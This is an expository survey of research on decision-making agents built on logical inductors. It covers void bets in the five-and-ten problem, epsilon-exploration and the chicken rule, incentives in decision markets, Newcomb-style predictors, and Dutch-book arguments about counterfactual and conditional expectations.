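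Their remedy is to ask for less than perfection. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns improving probabilities to logical sentences by running a market among betting programs. The market has these parts:

- A deductive process publishes proved sentences. On day n, for example, it may publish everything that PA proves in at most n characters.
- Each day every sentence has a price between 0 and 1. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents amounts to a probability of 50%.
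- Traders are programs that read the prices and decide how many shares in each sentence to buy or sell.

Suppose a share in "1 + 1 = 2" costs 90 cents, a share in "1 + 1 ≠ 2" costs 5 cents, and a share in Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim about prime numbers, costs 98 cents. A trader that can add and doubts the conjecture might buy four shares in "1 + 1 = 2", sell three in "1 + 1 ≠ 2" and sell one in the conjecture, at a net cost of $2.47.

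A trader exploits the market if its possible gains are unlimited while its possible losses are bounded. A gain or loss is possible if it occurs under some assignment of true and false that is consistent with the sentences published so far. Suppose the market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever and a trader bought one share a day. Once the deductive process published the sentence, each share would be worth $1, and the trader would gain another 50 cents every day after that, having risked only the finite sum it spent before publication. The logical induction criterion rules this out by requiring that no trader that runs in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the day's number) can exploit the market.

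Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an ordinary computer program can meet the criterion for any deductive process. Their construction merges the trading programs into one large trader and looks for prices at which that trader would neither buy nor sell. Such prices might not exist if traders could react abruptly. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Traders should buy it below that price and sell it otherwise, but a trader that jumped from buying to selling at 50 cents would trade at every price. The definition therefore requires each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, which guarantees a price in between where it makes no trade.

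A market that meets the criterion learns to price a series of theorems near $1 if an efficient program can list them, often long before their proofs appear. If nobody can efficiently predict late digits of π, it learns to give "the nth digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%. A market that kept missing such a pattern would offer some trader unlimited profit. But the market is only guaranteed to learn these prices eventually, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) write in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the same work, that they don't know whether logical inductors have good beliefs about "counterpossibilities", meaning what would follow if something logically impossible were true. An agent choosing between two bills needs such a belief about the bill it will not take.

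### A bet that never comes due

The obvious way to build an agent on a logical inductor is to let it take the action with the highest conditional expected utility. Let Pₙ be the market's prices on day n and Eₙ the expected values that those prices imply. A separate agent Aₙ faces the $5 and the $10 on each day. Its utility Uₙ is the sum it takes divided by ten, which keeps the utility between 0 and 1. The agent's program is:

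Aₙ = 5 if Eₙ[Uₙ | Aₙ = 5] > Eₙ[Uₙ | Aₙ = 10], and Aₙ = 10 otherwise.

One would hope that agents late in the series take the $10. Scott Garrabrant showed in 2017 that they may all take the $5.

His example uses conditional bets, which a trader can build from ordinary shares. To bet at price q that some claim X holds if the agent takes the $10, the trader buys one share in "Aₙ = 10 and X" and sells q shares in "Aₙ = 10". If the agent takes the $10, the trader gains 1 − q when X is true and loses q when X is false. If the agent takes the $5, all of these shares are worthless and the bet is void. When q is the market's conditional probability for X, the trade costs nothing to enter, because the money from the sale pays for the purchase.

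The failure then goes as follows.

1. Someone builds a logical inductor in the usual way but gives one trader most of the money.
2. This trader bets that the $5 has a utility of 0.5 and that the $10 has a utility of 0. The other traders have too little money to move the prices much.
3. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes the $5.
4. The bets about the $5 were accurate, so they cost the trader nothing. The bets about the $10 are void.
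5. The trader still has its money on the next day and makes the same bets again.

(This assumes that the deductive process settles each day's result before the next day. If it is slower, the trader can play the same trick on a sparser series of days.)

The market still meets the criterion, which excludes only errors that someone could exploit. A trader that knows the true value of the $10 can't profit from its knowledge, because its bets about the $10 are void too if the agent never takes it.

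The market gets this wrong even though PA quickly proves that taking the $10 has a utility of 1. Because of that proof, the market's price for "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ is not 1" goes to zero. But its price for "Aₙ = 10" also goes to zero, and the conditional expectation depends on the ratio of the two prices. The criterion makes both prices vanish but doesn't constrain that ratio. Where a fully informed agent is stopped by 0/0, the market divides one very small number by another and gets a definite answer, which can be anything.

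One could repair this example by making the prices obey the rules of propositional logic exactly and giving probability 1 to everything already proved. "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ is not 1" would then have a price of exactly 0, and the ratio would be correct as long as "Aₙ = 10" had a positive price. But this works only because the payoff has a short proof. The repair doesn't help when the consequences of an action are too hard to prove and the agent has to generalise from experience, which is when one would want a learning agent in the first place.

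Garrabrant's argument is also about the worst case. It shows that some logical inductors mislead the agent for ever, but not how many do. Because so many traders interact, it is hard to work out what a typical logical inductor would do, so theorists tend to consider the worst an unhelpful trader could do. Here, such a trader could keep misleading the agent for ever, so the criterion alone does not guarantee that the agent will take the $10.

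### The same trap in game theory

Economists had studied a similar pattern among people. In 1993 Drew Fudenberg and David Levine defined a self-confirming equilibrium as a situation in which every player does what is best given its beliefs, and nothing that happens in play contradicts those beliefs. The beliefs may still be wrong about moves that nobody makes. Suppose a firm stays out of a market because it expects the established seller to start a ruinous price war. If the seller would actually share the market peacefully, the firm never finds out, because it never enters. This is not a Nash equilibrium, which requires each player's strategy to be best against what the others would really do.

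The agent that takes the $5 is in the firm's position, except that its mistake is about its own payoff rather than a rival. It is also worse off than the firm, which might learn from watching a competitor enter. The agents in Garrabrant's series all run the same kind of program on the same market's prices, so if that market undervalues the $10, no agent in the series will take it and provide the missing example.

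The void bet also differs from the spurious proof that taking the $10 yields nothing. The proof makes its own conclusion true by leading the agent to take the $5, whereas the rich trader's bet is never settled. In both cases the agent rejects the $10 and so never gets the experience that would correct it.

### Making the bet come due

Epsilon-exploration gives the agent that experience. The agent takes each action with at least a small probability ε, whatever its estimated value. If ε is 1%, it takes the $10 on about one day in a hundred, even while it considers the $10 worthless. The rich trader has to pay on those days. If the trader starts with $1,000 and loses $1 each time, it runs out of money after 1,000 such days, or about 100,000 days in all, and better-informed traders can then correct the price.

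To get this benefit, the agent has to take the $10 sometimes. Subsidising traders to keep the price of "Aₙ = 10" above ε would make the conditional expectation well defined. But a bet about the $10 would still be void on every day the agent took the $5, so the rich trader would lose nothing.

Garrabrant's own version of the remedy needs no coin or other source of chance. His agent follows these rules in order:

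1. If Pₙ(Aₙ = 5) < ε, take the $5.
2. If Pₙ(Aₙ = 10) < ε, take the $10.
3. Otherwise take the bill with the higher conditional expected utility, and the $10 in a tie.

The first two rules, epsilon-chicken, make the agent take any action to which it assigns a probability below ε. Once the agent has learned to prefer the $10, it takes the $5 only when the price of "Aₙ = 5" is below ε. The sentence "Aₙ = 5" is therefore true exactly when its own price is below ε, just like the sentence about 50 cents, but with ε as the threshold.

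Logical inductors handle such sentences well. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if each sentence in a series is true exactly when the market prices it below p, those prices converge to p. They compare this to a friend with a very precise brain scanner who asks how likely it is that, at ten o'clock tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80%. If you become confident that the claim is true, it becomes false, and vice versa. You end up so close to 80% that you can't tell which side the scanner will show.

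In the same way, the price of "Aₙ = 5" settles close to ε, sometimes slightly above it and sometimes slightly below. The agent takes the $5 on the days when the price is below ε. A trader that could predict those days would make money until its trades removed the pattern. The agent's exploration is therefore pseudorandom. A fixed program determines it, but no efficient trader can predict it much better than by assigning it probability ε each time.

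With this change, the agent learns to take the $10 on all but a fraction ε of days, in the sense that the lower density of the days on which it takes the $5 is at most ε. The lower density is the lowest level to which the fraction of $5 days up to day N keeps returning as N grows. The bound allows long stretches in which the agent takes the $5 more often. If the fraction settles at 1%, the agent earns an average of $9.95 a day, so exploring costs it 5 cents a day. The loss would be far larger if the rejected action did lasting harm.

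A commenter on *Musings on Exploration*, a forum post that opposes exploration steps, explains why exploration can help even with a choice that an agent faces only once. The commenter considers a series of agents, each a larger version of the ones before it, and most of the exploration an agent learns from happened in the smaller ones. An agent with a brain of size 10^1000 can simulate one with a brain of size 10^999 in the same situation and see the result of its choice. The post's author accepts this but points out that it doesn't reduce the amount of exploring, since the agents in the series keep exploring forever.

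### Why the agent must not foresee its exploration

Exploring on a fixed schedule would be simpler than exploring at random, but it fails because the rich trader can predict the schedule. Suppose the agent takes the $10 on every hundredth day and otherwise follows its estimates. It gets as much experience of the $10 as it would by exploring at random with a probability of 1%. But the trader makes no bets about the $10 on those days and repeats its old bets on all the others, when they are void because the agent takes the $5. The market learns that the $10 is valuable on day 100, day 200 and so on, and the agent keeps taking the $5 on the other 99% of days.

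Demski and Garrabrant make the general point that if an agent can tell it isn't about to explore, it can treat the present case as different from the cases in which it explored, and need not apply what it learned from them. Those cases are its only data on any action it takes only when exploring. Unpredictable exploration forces the agent to use them, because when it estimates the value of taking the $10, it can't rule out that it is about to explore.

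The conditional expectation Eₙ[Uₙ | Aₙ = 10] averages over the ways the agent might take the $10. If exploration is unpredictable, the market assigns probability ε to the agent exploring today, and past explorations show what happens when it does. But if the market assigns zero probability to exploration today, there is nothing to average over. Similarly, if an agent that reasons by proof could prove in advance that it would not explore, spurious counterfactuals about the $10 could return.

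The agent can use a coin flip to decide when to explore if it forms its estimates before it sees the result, but it can't use a random-number generator whose output it can compute. Epsilon-chicken avoids this problem because it responds to whatever the agent has learned about its own behaviour. If the market detected a pattern showing that the agent would not take the $10 today, the price of "Aₙ = 10" would fall below ε, and the agent would take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant therefore recommend this kind of exploration, in which the agent does something else when it is too confident about its next action.

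This only prevents the agent from predicting its own exploration. A predictor in the environment may still foresee it. If the predictor doesn't, an exploratory action can have different consequences from the same action taken routinely.

### From the chicken rule to random exploration

The chicken rule concerns proofs and exploration concerns experience, so they may look like unrelated tricks. Demski connects them in *Troll Bridge* through a chain of four rules:

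1. If you can prove that you will not take an action, take it.
2. If your probability of taking an action is 0, take it.
3. If your probability of taking an action is below ε, take it.
4. With probability ε, take the action at random.

Stating the rule in terms of probability zero instead of proof changes very little. For agents that give probability 0 to everything they can disprove and a positive probability to everything else, the two rules are equivalent. The version with probabilities makes it clear that the rule exists to keep conditional expected utility from becoming 0/0. As before, a sound reasoner loses nothing by adopting the rule, because the rule never forces it to take an action.

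Epsilon-chicken raises the threshold from 0 to ε, so the agent actually takes actions it would otherwise only have threatened to take, and it keeps doing so for as long as it runs. Benson-Tilsen's infinitesimals showed that a probability just above zero was not enough. Demski's reason for the higher threshold is that an agent presumably has little experience of actions it hardly ever takes, so its beliefs about their consequences are no more trustworthy than the result of dividing by zero.

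Epsilon-chicken gets its unpredictability from the agent's own probabilities, while epsilon-exploration replaces the threshold with a random draw from outside the agent. If an agent correctly gives each bill a probability of 50%, it already gets plenty of experience of both, so epsilon-chicken never interferes with its choice. Epsilon-exploration still interferes at its usual rate.

Demski relates the chicken rule to exploration because both help an agent evaluate an action. The chicken rule ensures that the agent's beliefs always allow for a consistent situation in which it takes the action, so it can reason sensibly about that situation. Exploration gives the agent past cases of taking the action, from which it can estimate the results. A typical reinforcement learner, which improves by trial and error and never reasons about its own program, doesn't need the chicken rule but still has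 to explore.

The analogy persuasively explains why both methods exist, but the two methods don't offer the same assurance. In problems where the chicken rule works, it protects the agent's first decision. Exploration gives good estimates only after many similar decisions, and someone has to suffer the consequences of the bad ones.

### Forecasters who gain nothing by being right

Researchers who study decision markets have reached a similar conclusion. In these markets, forecasters predict what would happen under each of several actions, and a decision maker uses the predictions to choose one. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes the simplest way to choose, the MAX rule, which always selects the action with the highest predicted chance of success. The agent without exploration uses the same rule, with forecasts from its logical inductor.

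Forecasters usually get their reward through a proper scoring rule, a formula that scores the forecast against the actual outcome. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) explains that a forecaster who wants the highest expected score under such a rule will report as accurately as it can. But when the forecasts determine the action, the rule no longer ensures accurate reports, because the decision maker takes only one action and can check only the forecasts about that action.

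A forecaster can earn more by lying, even when the lie leads the decision maker to choose the worse action. Suppose the market gives action X an 80% chance of success and action Y a 20% chance. A forecaster knows that the figure for X is right and that Y's real chance is 50%. The market pays for improvements in accuracy, measured by the squared difference between forecast and outcome. If the forecaster honestly raises Y to 50%, the decision maker still takes X, and the correction to Y earns nothing because Y is not tried. If the forecaster also lowers X to 40%, the decision maker takes Y. The correction to Y then earns 0.3² = 0.09 on average, and the false forecast for X is never checked.

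No payment formula can strictly reward honesty under the MAX rule. Suppose two forecasters agree about everything except an action that the decision maker will not take on either's report. Neither expects to see that action's outcome, so a given report has the same expected payment whichever of them gives it. If neither can gain by lying, the two reports must therefore have the same expected payment, and neither forecaster loses by giving the other's report. Yiling Chen and Ian Kash first established the underlying condition in 2011, and *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) also derives it. When an action has probability 0, the forecaster's expected payment can't vary with its beliefs about that action.

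Chen, Kash, Ruberry and Shnayder concluded that strict incentives for honest forecasts require the decision maker to give every action a positive probability. The payments then have to make up for how seldom the decision maker takes some of the actions, which they can do by dividing each score by the probability of the action taken. If φ is that probability and s is the ordinary score, the expected payment is

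φ · (s / φ) = s,

so φ cancels. *Securities Based Decision Markets* describes the effect: the forecaster expects the same payoff as if it were taking part in a separate prediction market for each action, with every one of them sure to pay out.

Suppose the decision maker takes the favoured action 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. The score for the unlikely action is now multiplied by 100. The honest correction to Y adds 0.09 × 100 = 9 to the forecaster's score when the decision maker takes Y, which is still 0.09 on average. Lowering the forecast for X from 80% to 40% reduces the score by 0.4² = 0.16 on average, however unlikely the decision maker becomes to take X. The lie therefore changes the average score by 0.09 − 0.16 = −0.07, so the forecaster does better to be honest about both actions.

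The void bet is a case of this problem, though the rich trader doesn't lie to make a profit. It loses nothing when it is wrong, and better-informed traders earn nothing for being right. A logical inductor makes up for rare actions through repetition, rather than by multiplying payments by 1/φ. Bets about the $10 are settled on only about one day in a hundred, but there are infinitely many days, so a trader that is right about the $10 can keep earning from it. The decision market doesn't need an endless series of decisions, but someone must be able to cover payments a hundred times the normal size, and the multiplier grows as the decision maker explores less.

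### How small can ε be?

If exploration leads to worse outcomes, a designer will want to make ε tiny. The void bet suggests that any positive value is enough in the long run. But in any finite time, estimates for rare actions are worse than those for common ones. *Musings on Exploration* cites a theorem to this effect from Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's work on optimal polynomial-time estimators, which give, roughly, the best estimates an efficient program can make of quantities it can't compute exactly.

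The theorem describes how to estimate a quantity given that some event occurs. One estimates the event's probability, p, and then a second quantity that equals the original when the event occurs and 0 when it doesn't. Dividing the second estimate by the first gives an optimal conditional estimate, but it also multiplies any error by 1/p.

Suppose the agent takes the $10 with probability 1%. The second quantity is then 1% of $10, or 10 cents. If the agent underestimates it by 6 cents, it values the $10 at $0.04 / 0.01 = $4 and prefers the $5. If it took the $10 half the time, the same error would give an estimate of $4.94 / 0.5 = $9.88, and the agent would still prefer the $10. At a probability of 0.1%, an error of 0.6 cents would lower the estimate to $4.

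This is why *Musings on Exploration* argues that the problem is not limited to events of probability zero. The estimate gets steadily worse as the action becomes rarer. An agent that explores a tenth as often loses a tenth as much by exploring, but it needs estimates ten times as accurate to be equally safe from rejecting the better bill, and it has a tenth as many trials from which to get them.

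## Does a random action show what the same action would do if chosen deliberately?

An exploring agent's estimate for an action it usually rejects comes almost entirely from the days when it took that action at random. More trials make the estimate more accurate, but only for those days. This doesn't matter if nobody predicts the agent's choice, since a $10 bill is worth the same whether the agent took it on purpose or by chance. It can matter a lot if someone does, because they can foresee a habit and adjust to it, but often can't foresee a random departure from it.

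Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that explores at random and applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants someone with too much integrity to steal, even if that person expects to get away with it, and is either an excellent judge of character or able to read the agent's source code. A random theft might work out very well for the agent, because the interviewer may be unable to predict it or may see no point in punishing a single anomaly. But all the agent's evidence about theft comes from times when people trusted it not to steal. If it concluded from this evidence that it should steal regularly, interviewers would see that in its code and stop hiring it.

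In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), Garrabrant traces the problem to why an exploring agent takes an action. It may do so because the action has the highest expected utility or because the exploration rule forces it. The reason can affect trivial things, such as how long the program runs, but also how well others can predict the action. Garrabrant considers this a larger problem than the obvious danger that an exploring agent making many decisions will eventually take a disastrous action.

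### When the agent profits from a forecast

Garrabrant changes the five-and-ten problem so that the agent earns a little for taking the 10 and much more if a predictor expects it to take the 5. The predictor is the agent's own logical inductor, so it knows exactly as much as the agent does. He gives no particular sums that matter to the argument, so suppose for illustration that taking the 10 earns $1 and taking the 5 earns nothing. The agent also receives $100 times q, where q is the probability that the market gives today to its taking the 5:

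Uₙ = 1 + 100q if Aₙ = 10, and Uₙ = 100q if Aₙ = 5, where q = Pₙ(Aₙ = 5).

Suppose the agent explores the other action on 1% of days and starts out with the habit of taking the 5.

1. The market knows the habit, so q is 0.99 and the agent earns $99 on an ordinary day.
2. When the agent explores and takes the 10, the market has not foreseen it. So q is still 0.99, and the agent earns $100.
3. The agent learns that the 10 pays $1 more, and makes a habit of taking the 10.
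4. The market learns the new habit and q falls to 0.01. The agent now earns $2 on an ordinary day.
5. When the agent explores and takes the 5, q is still 0.01, so it earns only $1. The 10 still looks better, and the agent keeps taking it.

The agent's average daily earnings fall from $99.01 to $1.99. Every comparison it made was accurate, because on any given day the 10 pays $1 more.

A cruder learner might do better. If it had followed each habit for equally long and averaged its earnings from each action, the averages would be about $98 for taking the 5 and $3 for taking the 10, so it would go back to taking the 5. The logical inductor doesn't make this profitable mistake, because it can read today's q from its own prices and estimate what each action adds, given that q. Garrabrant explains that q is a constant the agent can look up, and it stays the same whichever action the agent explores.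 The agent's knowledge of itself therefore removes the correlation between its action and the large reward.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) prove a related result in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. A reinforcement learner that chooses by estimating the value of each action can converge to a policy, or general rule of behaviour, only if the policy is ratifiable. A ratifiable policy chooses only actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy. Habitually taking the 5 isn't ratifiable, because an agent with that habit could gain $1 by taking the 10.

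Garrabrant's problem is essentially Newcomb's problem with a predictor no more powerful than the agent. A more powerful predictor could also foresee the exploration, and would reward exploring the 5 and penalise exploring the 10. With a perfect predictor and the same payoffs, the 5 brings $100 and the 10 brings $1, so the agent learns from exploring to take the 5. An imperfect predictor can have the same effect. If it foresees the agent's action on a random fraction r of days and relies on q on the others, the 5 is better by 100r − 1 dollars on average, so the agent learns to take the 5 instead of the 10 once r exceeds 1%.

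The same thing happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. Suppose, again for illustration, that mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. The imitator cooperates with probability c, its estimate of the probability that the agent will cooperate. The agent then expects

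3c from cooperating, and 5c + 1(1 − c) = 1 + 4c from defecting.

Defecting brings 1 + c more than cooperating, whatever the value of c. If the agent usually cooperates, c is 0.99, so cooperating brings 2.97 and an unforeseen defection brings 4.96. The agent learns to defect, and the imitator gradually learns to expect this. Once c has fallen to 0.01, defecting brings only 1.04, but cooperating brings even less, 0.03. The agent now gets nearly two points less a round because of its defections, but it never learns that they caused the loss, because it treats the imitator's forecast as independent of its action. Slepnev's agent cooperated with an exact copy of itself because PA proved that both would return the same action. The imitator, however, copies only a forecast of the agent's action, and the forecast misses defections that result from exploration.

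### When the predictor is weaker than the agent

Gary Drescher's problem, Agent Simulates Predictor, suggests that being able to outthink the predictor can hurt the agent. The agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor simple enough to simulate, so it works out whether the opaque box is full before choosing, treats the contents as settled, and takes both boxes. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can reason in general terms that such an agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

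*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives a formal version, similar to one that Slepnev published in 2011. The predictor searches for proofs up to a fixed length in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that PA is sound. The agent searches for proofs in PA, with no limit on length. It looks for a proof that some action leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing, and takes the action named in the first proof it finds.

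If the predictor fills the box, PA can prove that the box is full, because the predictor's search is finite. PA then proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, so the agent takes both. If the predictor leaves the box empty, PA can prove that too. The best payoff the agent finds is then $1,000 for taking both boxes, so it takes both again. ZFC has short proofs of both cases, so the predictor proves that the agent takes both boxes. It therefore leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

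The outcome changes if the agent reasons in ZFC with a limit on proof length and the predictor searches through PA. ZFC then proves that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. So the agent can prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000, and it takes one box. This agent trusts the predictor's proof system, whereas the agent that reasons in PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent. A commenter on the post grants that taking both boxes might be right for an agent with so little reason to trust the predictor, but still worries that PA proves "if the agent takes one box, it gets nothing" without also proving that one box yields $1,000,000.

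*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) restates the problem for logical inductors. These learn to trust the results of stronger proof systems, so the two kinds of strength, computing time and axioms, reduce to one. The agent can run its market for n steps, and the predictor can run its own for only a smaller number, g(n). The predictor eventually learns any habit the agent settles into, but if g(n) is small enough, the agent can compute exactly what the predictor has forecast today.

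Random exploration then leads the agent to the same bad choice as before. The predictor can't foresee which days are exploratory, so the contents of the box don't depend on whether the agent explores. Whether the box is full or empty, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one. The agent learns to take both, the predictor learns to expect this, and the box is empty from then on. To learn the value of reliably taking one box, the agent would have to try it in a way the predictor could anticipate.

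### Exploration that the predictor can foresee

Demski's *Predictable Exploration* (2017) considers a remedy in which the agent still explores on a small fraction of days, but chooses them with pseudorandom numbers that the predictor can easily compute. In Garrabrant's problem, if everyone knows that the agent will take the 5 on a certain day, q is 1 and the agent earns $100. On an ordinary day, it takes the 10 and earns about $1, because the market confidently predicts that choice too. The exploration days therefore give the agent evidence of what it would earn by taking the 5 predictably.

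But Garrabrant's predictor is also the market that the agent uses to judge its actions. If the market can foresee the exploration, the method fails for the same reason that exploring on a fixed schedule did, because nothing makes the agent apply what it learns on exploration days to other days. Demski therefore warns that the conditional expectations may be undefined or of poor quality. Exploration that the agent can't foresee solves this problem, and exploration that others can foresee would solve the problem with predictors, but the same market can't both foresee the exploration and fail to foresee it.

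Predictability also hurts an agent in games. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an opponent that can foresee the agent's cooperation can defect. The agent then learns that predictable cooperation leads to poor outcomes, and defects. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, where the best strategy is to randomise, a foreseeable move loses. Demski explains in the comments that foreseeable exploration of single actions can teach an agent about equilibria in which each player makes a fixed move, but gives it no useful information about equilibria that require random moves.

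He describes another way a perfect predictor can spoil exploration, this time with epsilon-chicken. In a variant of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the predictor fills the large box only if it foresees that the agent, on seeing it full, would leave the small one. So the agent sees a full box only when it is about to take only that box. If this happened often, the agent would learn that it almost never takes both boxes in that situation. Its probability of taking both would then fall below ε, and the rule would make it take both. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty, so the agent sees a full box only finitely many times and an empty one from then on.

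Demski suggests that agents explore policies rather than single actions to avoid exploitation in games. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a policy can set the agent's probability of cooperating based on the other player's probability. His example, NicerBot, cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it expects from its opponent. Nearly matching the opponent gives the opponent a reason to cooperate. The small addition leads two NicerBots to raise each other's probability of cooperating, whereas two players that matched each other exactly could remain at any level of cooperation, including none. If other players can foresee when the agent will try NicerBot, they can respond by cooperating, and the agent can learn that the policy works well.

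However, many opponents wouldn't respond this way. NicerBot resembles the imitator in Garrabrant's example, and an agent that learns from unforeseen exploration will defect against it. A more sophisticated opponent might also defect to teach the agent an even more generous policy. Demski is willing to set these objections aside for the sake of partial progress.

This leaves the problem of poor estimates when the agent can foresee its own exploration. Nesov had earlier suggested that the agent in Drescher's problem might decide quickly, without simulating the predictor, so that the predictor has a chance to work out what it will do. Demski similarly proposes that the agent run its market for only a short time, f(n), and use those early prices to choose a policy for how to act on the market's later, better-informed prices. The early market can't predict exploration, so its estimates avoid the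 problem, but a predictor that runs for longer can foresee the exploration.

This solves Agent Simulates Predictor if f(n) is small enough relative to g(n). The predictor can then reproduce the agent's choice of policy and respond to it, and the agent learns that the box is full when its policy is to take one box. If the predictor fills the box in proportion to its confidence that the agent will take one box, the agent does best by always taking one. If the predictor fills the box whenever its confidence is at least 95%, the best policy is to take one box with a probability just above 95%. The agent then always gets the full box, and gets the extra $1,000 almost 5% of the time.

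The drawback is that the agent makes its most important choice when it knows least. Early prices in a logical inductor can be very poor, and Demski admits that he has no principle for deciding when they are sensible enough. If f grows more slowly, the method can handle weaker predictors, but the agent takes longer to reach reasonable policies. He calls the method a dirty trick that gives little insight into the problem. The method also doesn't carry over to agents that rely on proofs. Such an agent would have to decide early enough for the predictor to prove its choice, but late enough to have verified that the predictor's conclusions are sound, and he thinks it very unlikely that any stage meets both conditions.

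A commenter on *Predictable Exploration* says that an agent that plays chicken, or explores at random, cuts every link it can between itself and its surroundings by doing what a forecast rules out. It then counts whatever remains correlated with its action as something it causes. This helps against an opponent who wants to guess the agent's move and beat it, but it also cuts links the agent would want to keep, such as a partner's ability to foresee that it will cooperate. The commenter would like the agent to choose predictably which links to keep, but notes that this brings back the problem of judging the options it doesn't choose.

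### Learning from all days or only from exploration

The agents above judge an action by all the occasions on which they took it. They could instead use only the exploratory ones, following the logic of a randomised trial. If the agent took an action at random, its usual reasons for taking that action can't distort the result. Demski compares logical-inductor agents of both types. Both explore when a sentence Sₙ is true, where Sₙ is true exactly when the market prices it below ε. On other days they choose as follows:

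- **LIEDT**, the evidential version, takes the action with the highest Eₙ[Uₙ | Aₙ = a].
- **LICDT**, the causal version, takes the action with the highest Eₙ[Uₙ | Aₙ = a and Sₙ].

LIEDT takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem when the predictor uses the same logical inductor as the agent, although evidential decision theory usually favours taking only one. The agent's knowledge of its own policy already includes everything the predictor knows about its choice, so the choice gives no further evidence about the prediction. Garrabrant's agent takes the 10 for the same reason.

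In a problem called XOR blackmail, LICDT learns to pay, whereas textbook causal decision theory refuses. A disaster costing $2 happens on 1% of occasions, and a researcher can foresee both the disaster and the agent's behaviour. If either the disaster is coming or the agent would pay on receiving a letter, but not both, the researcher sends the agent a letter asking for $1. When LICDT receives a letter, it loses $1 if it explores by paying, because there is never a disaster, and $2 if it explores by refusing, because there always is one. It therefore learns to pay, although paying does nothing to prevent the disaster. An agent that always refuses loses an average of 2 cents per occasion, while one that always pays loses an average of $1.01, because it also pays $1 on the 99% of occasions without a disaster.

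Exploration doesn't work as a randomised trial here because the researcher foresees its result and uses it to decide whether to send the letter. Demski concludes that the agents' behaviour depends less on which formula they use than on whether the predictor knows more about their actions than they do. He claims, without giving a full proof, that both agents take one box and pay the blackmailer if the predictor is perfect, and that both take two boxes and refuse to pay if it is fallible. An agent that learns from its own experiments treats a prediction of its action as an effect of that action if the predictor knows more about the action than the agent does, even if the prediction came first.

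There is also a simple reason why the two agents should usually agree. Once an agent has settled on one action, it takes the others only when it explores, so both formulas judge those others by the same days. The formulas can still give different values to the habitual action if it pays differently when the agent chooses it deliberately. Demski sets such problems aside as unfair, because an environment that responds to the agent's reasons could punish any decision theory it liked. (Troll Bridge, in which a troll punishes the agent for crossing a bridge for the wrong reason, is such a problem.)

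Demski's proof that the agents agree covers only an easy case, where each action has a fixed payoff and no two payoffs are equal. Both agents eventually learn the correct ranking of the actions by exploring, and then take the best action except when exploring. He conjectures that they can also settle into the same patterns of behaviour when the payoff depends continuously on the market's probabilities for the agent's actions, as it does in Garrabrant's problem.

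Some philosophers think the two theories should agree for a different reason. Schwarz's *A dutch book against CDT?* discusses the view that deliberating agents should not treat their actions as evidence about the past. On that view, taking one box is no evidence that the predictor has filled it, so evidential decision theory also takes both boxes. LIEDT also comes to treat its action as independent of the earlier prediction, by learning about itself, but only when the predictor knows no more than it does. A better-informed predictor would give it evidence that its action and the prediction are correlated.

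### Must counterfactual and conditional expectations agree?

Demski also argues that an agent is open to a Dutch book if its counterfactual expectation for an action differs from its conditional expectation. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one, although together they guarantee a loss. The counterfactual expectation, C(a), is the utility the agent thinks action a would bring, and the conditional expectation, E(a), is its expected utility conditional on taking a. C can come from any account of counterfactuals, physical or logical.

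Suppose the agent has a 10% probability of taking a, with C(a) = $10 and E(a) = $20.

1. Before the decision, a bookmaker offers a bet that pays U − $10 if the agent takes a, and nothing otherwise. (If U is below $10, the agent pays the difference.) The agent's conditional expectation for this payment is $10, so the bet is worth 10% of $10, or $1. The agent gladly buys it for 50 cents.
2. While the agent is deciding, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for 25 cents. The agent now judges each action by its counterfactual expectation. If it took a, it would expect U to be $10, so the bet would pay nothing. If it took any other action, the bet would be void. Whatever it does, it prefers to sell.
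3. The agent has lost 25 cents and no longer has the bet.

If C(a) is higher than E(a), the bookmaker reverses the bet. He needs only the two expectations and the probability of a, all of which the agent knows, so he has no inside information. The agent also learns nothing between buying the bet and selling it. Demski assumes that the bet is too small to change which action the agent prefers.

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) makes a related argument in the philosophical literature. It describes a single choice in which an agent that follows causal decision theory loses money on average, then extends it to a Dutch book, a series of choices over time that guarantees a loss.

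Demski's argument works only if the agent gives a positive probability to a. Otherwise E(a) is 0/0 and the agent would pay nothing for the bet. The lower the probability, the less the bookmaker can take. If the agent takes a 1% of the time, the bet in the example is worth only 10 cents. An agent with inconsistent expectations about an action therefore loses very little if the action is rare, and nothing if it knows it won't take the action. The chicken rule and exploration both help provide the positive probabilities the argument needs.

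The main objection, from Alex Mennen, is that the argument fails when those probabilities come from exploration. Suppose the agent chooses an intended action, and a random process sometimes makes it take a instead. The agent sells the bet back only as part of its intended action, for which the bet is worthless anyway. If the random process makes it take a, it still holds the bet and can collect on it. So the agent doesn't lose in every case, and there is no Dutch book. Letting the agent also decide whether to sell when it explores doesn't restore the Dutch book, because it would then have to judge a as an exploratory action and would see that the bet is worth keeping.

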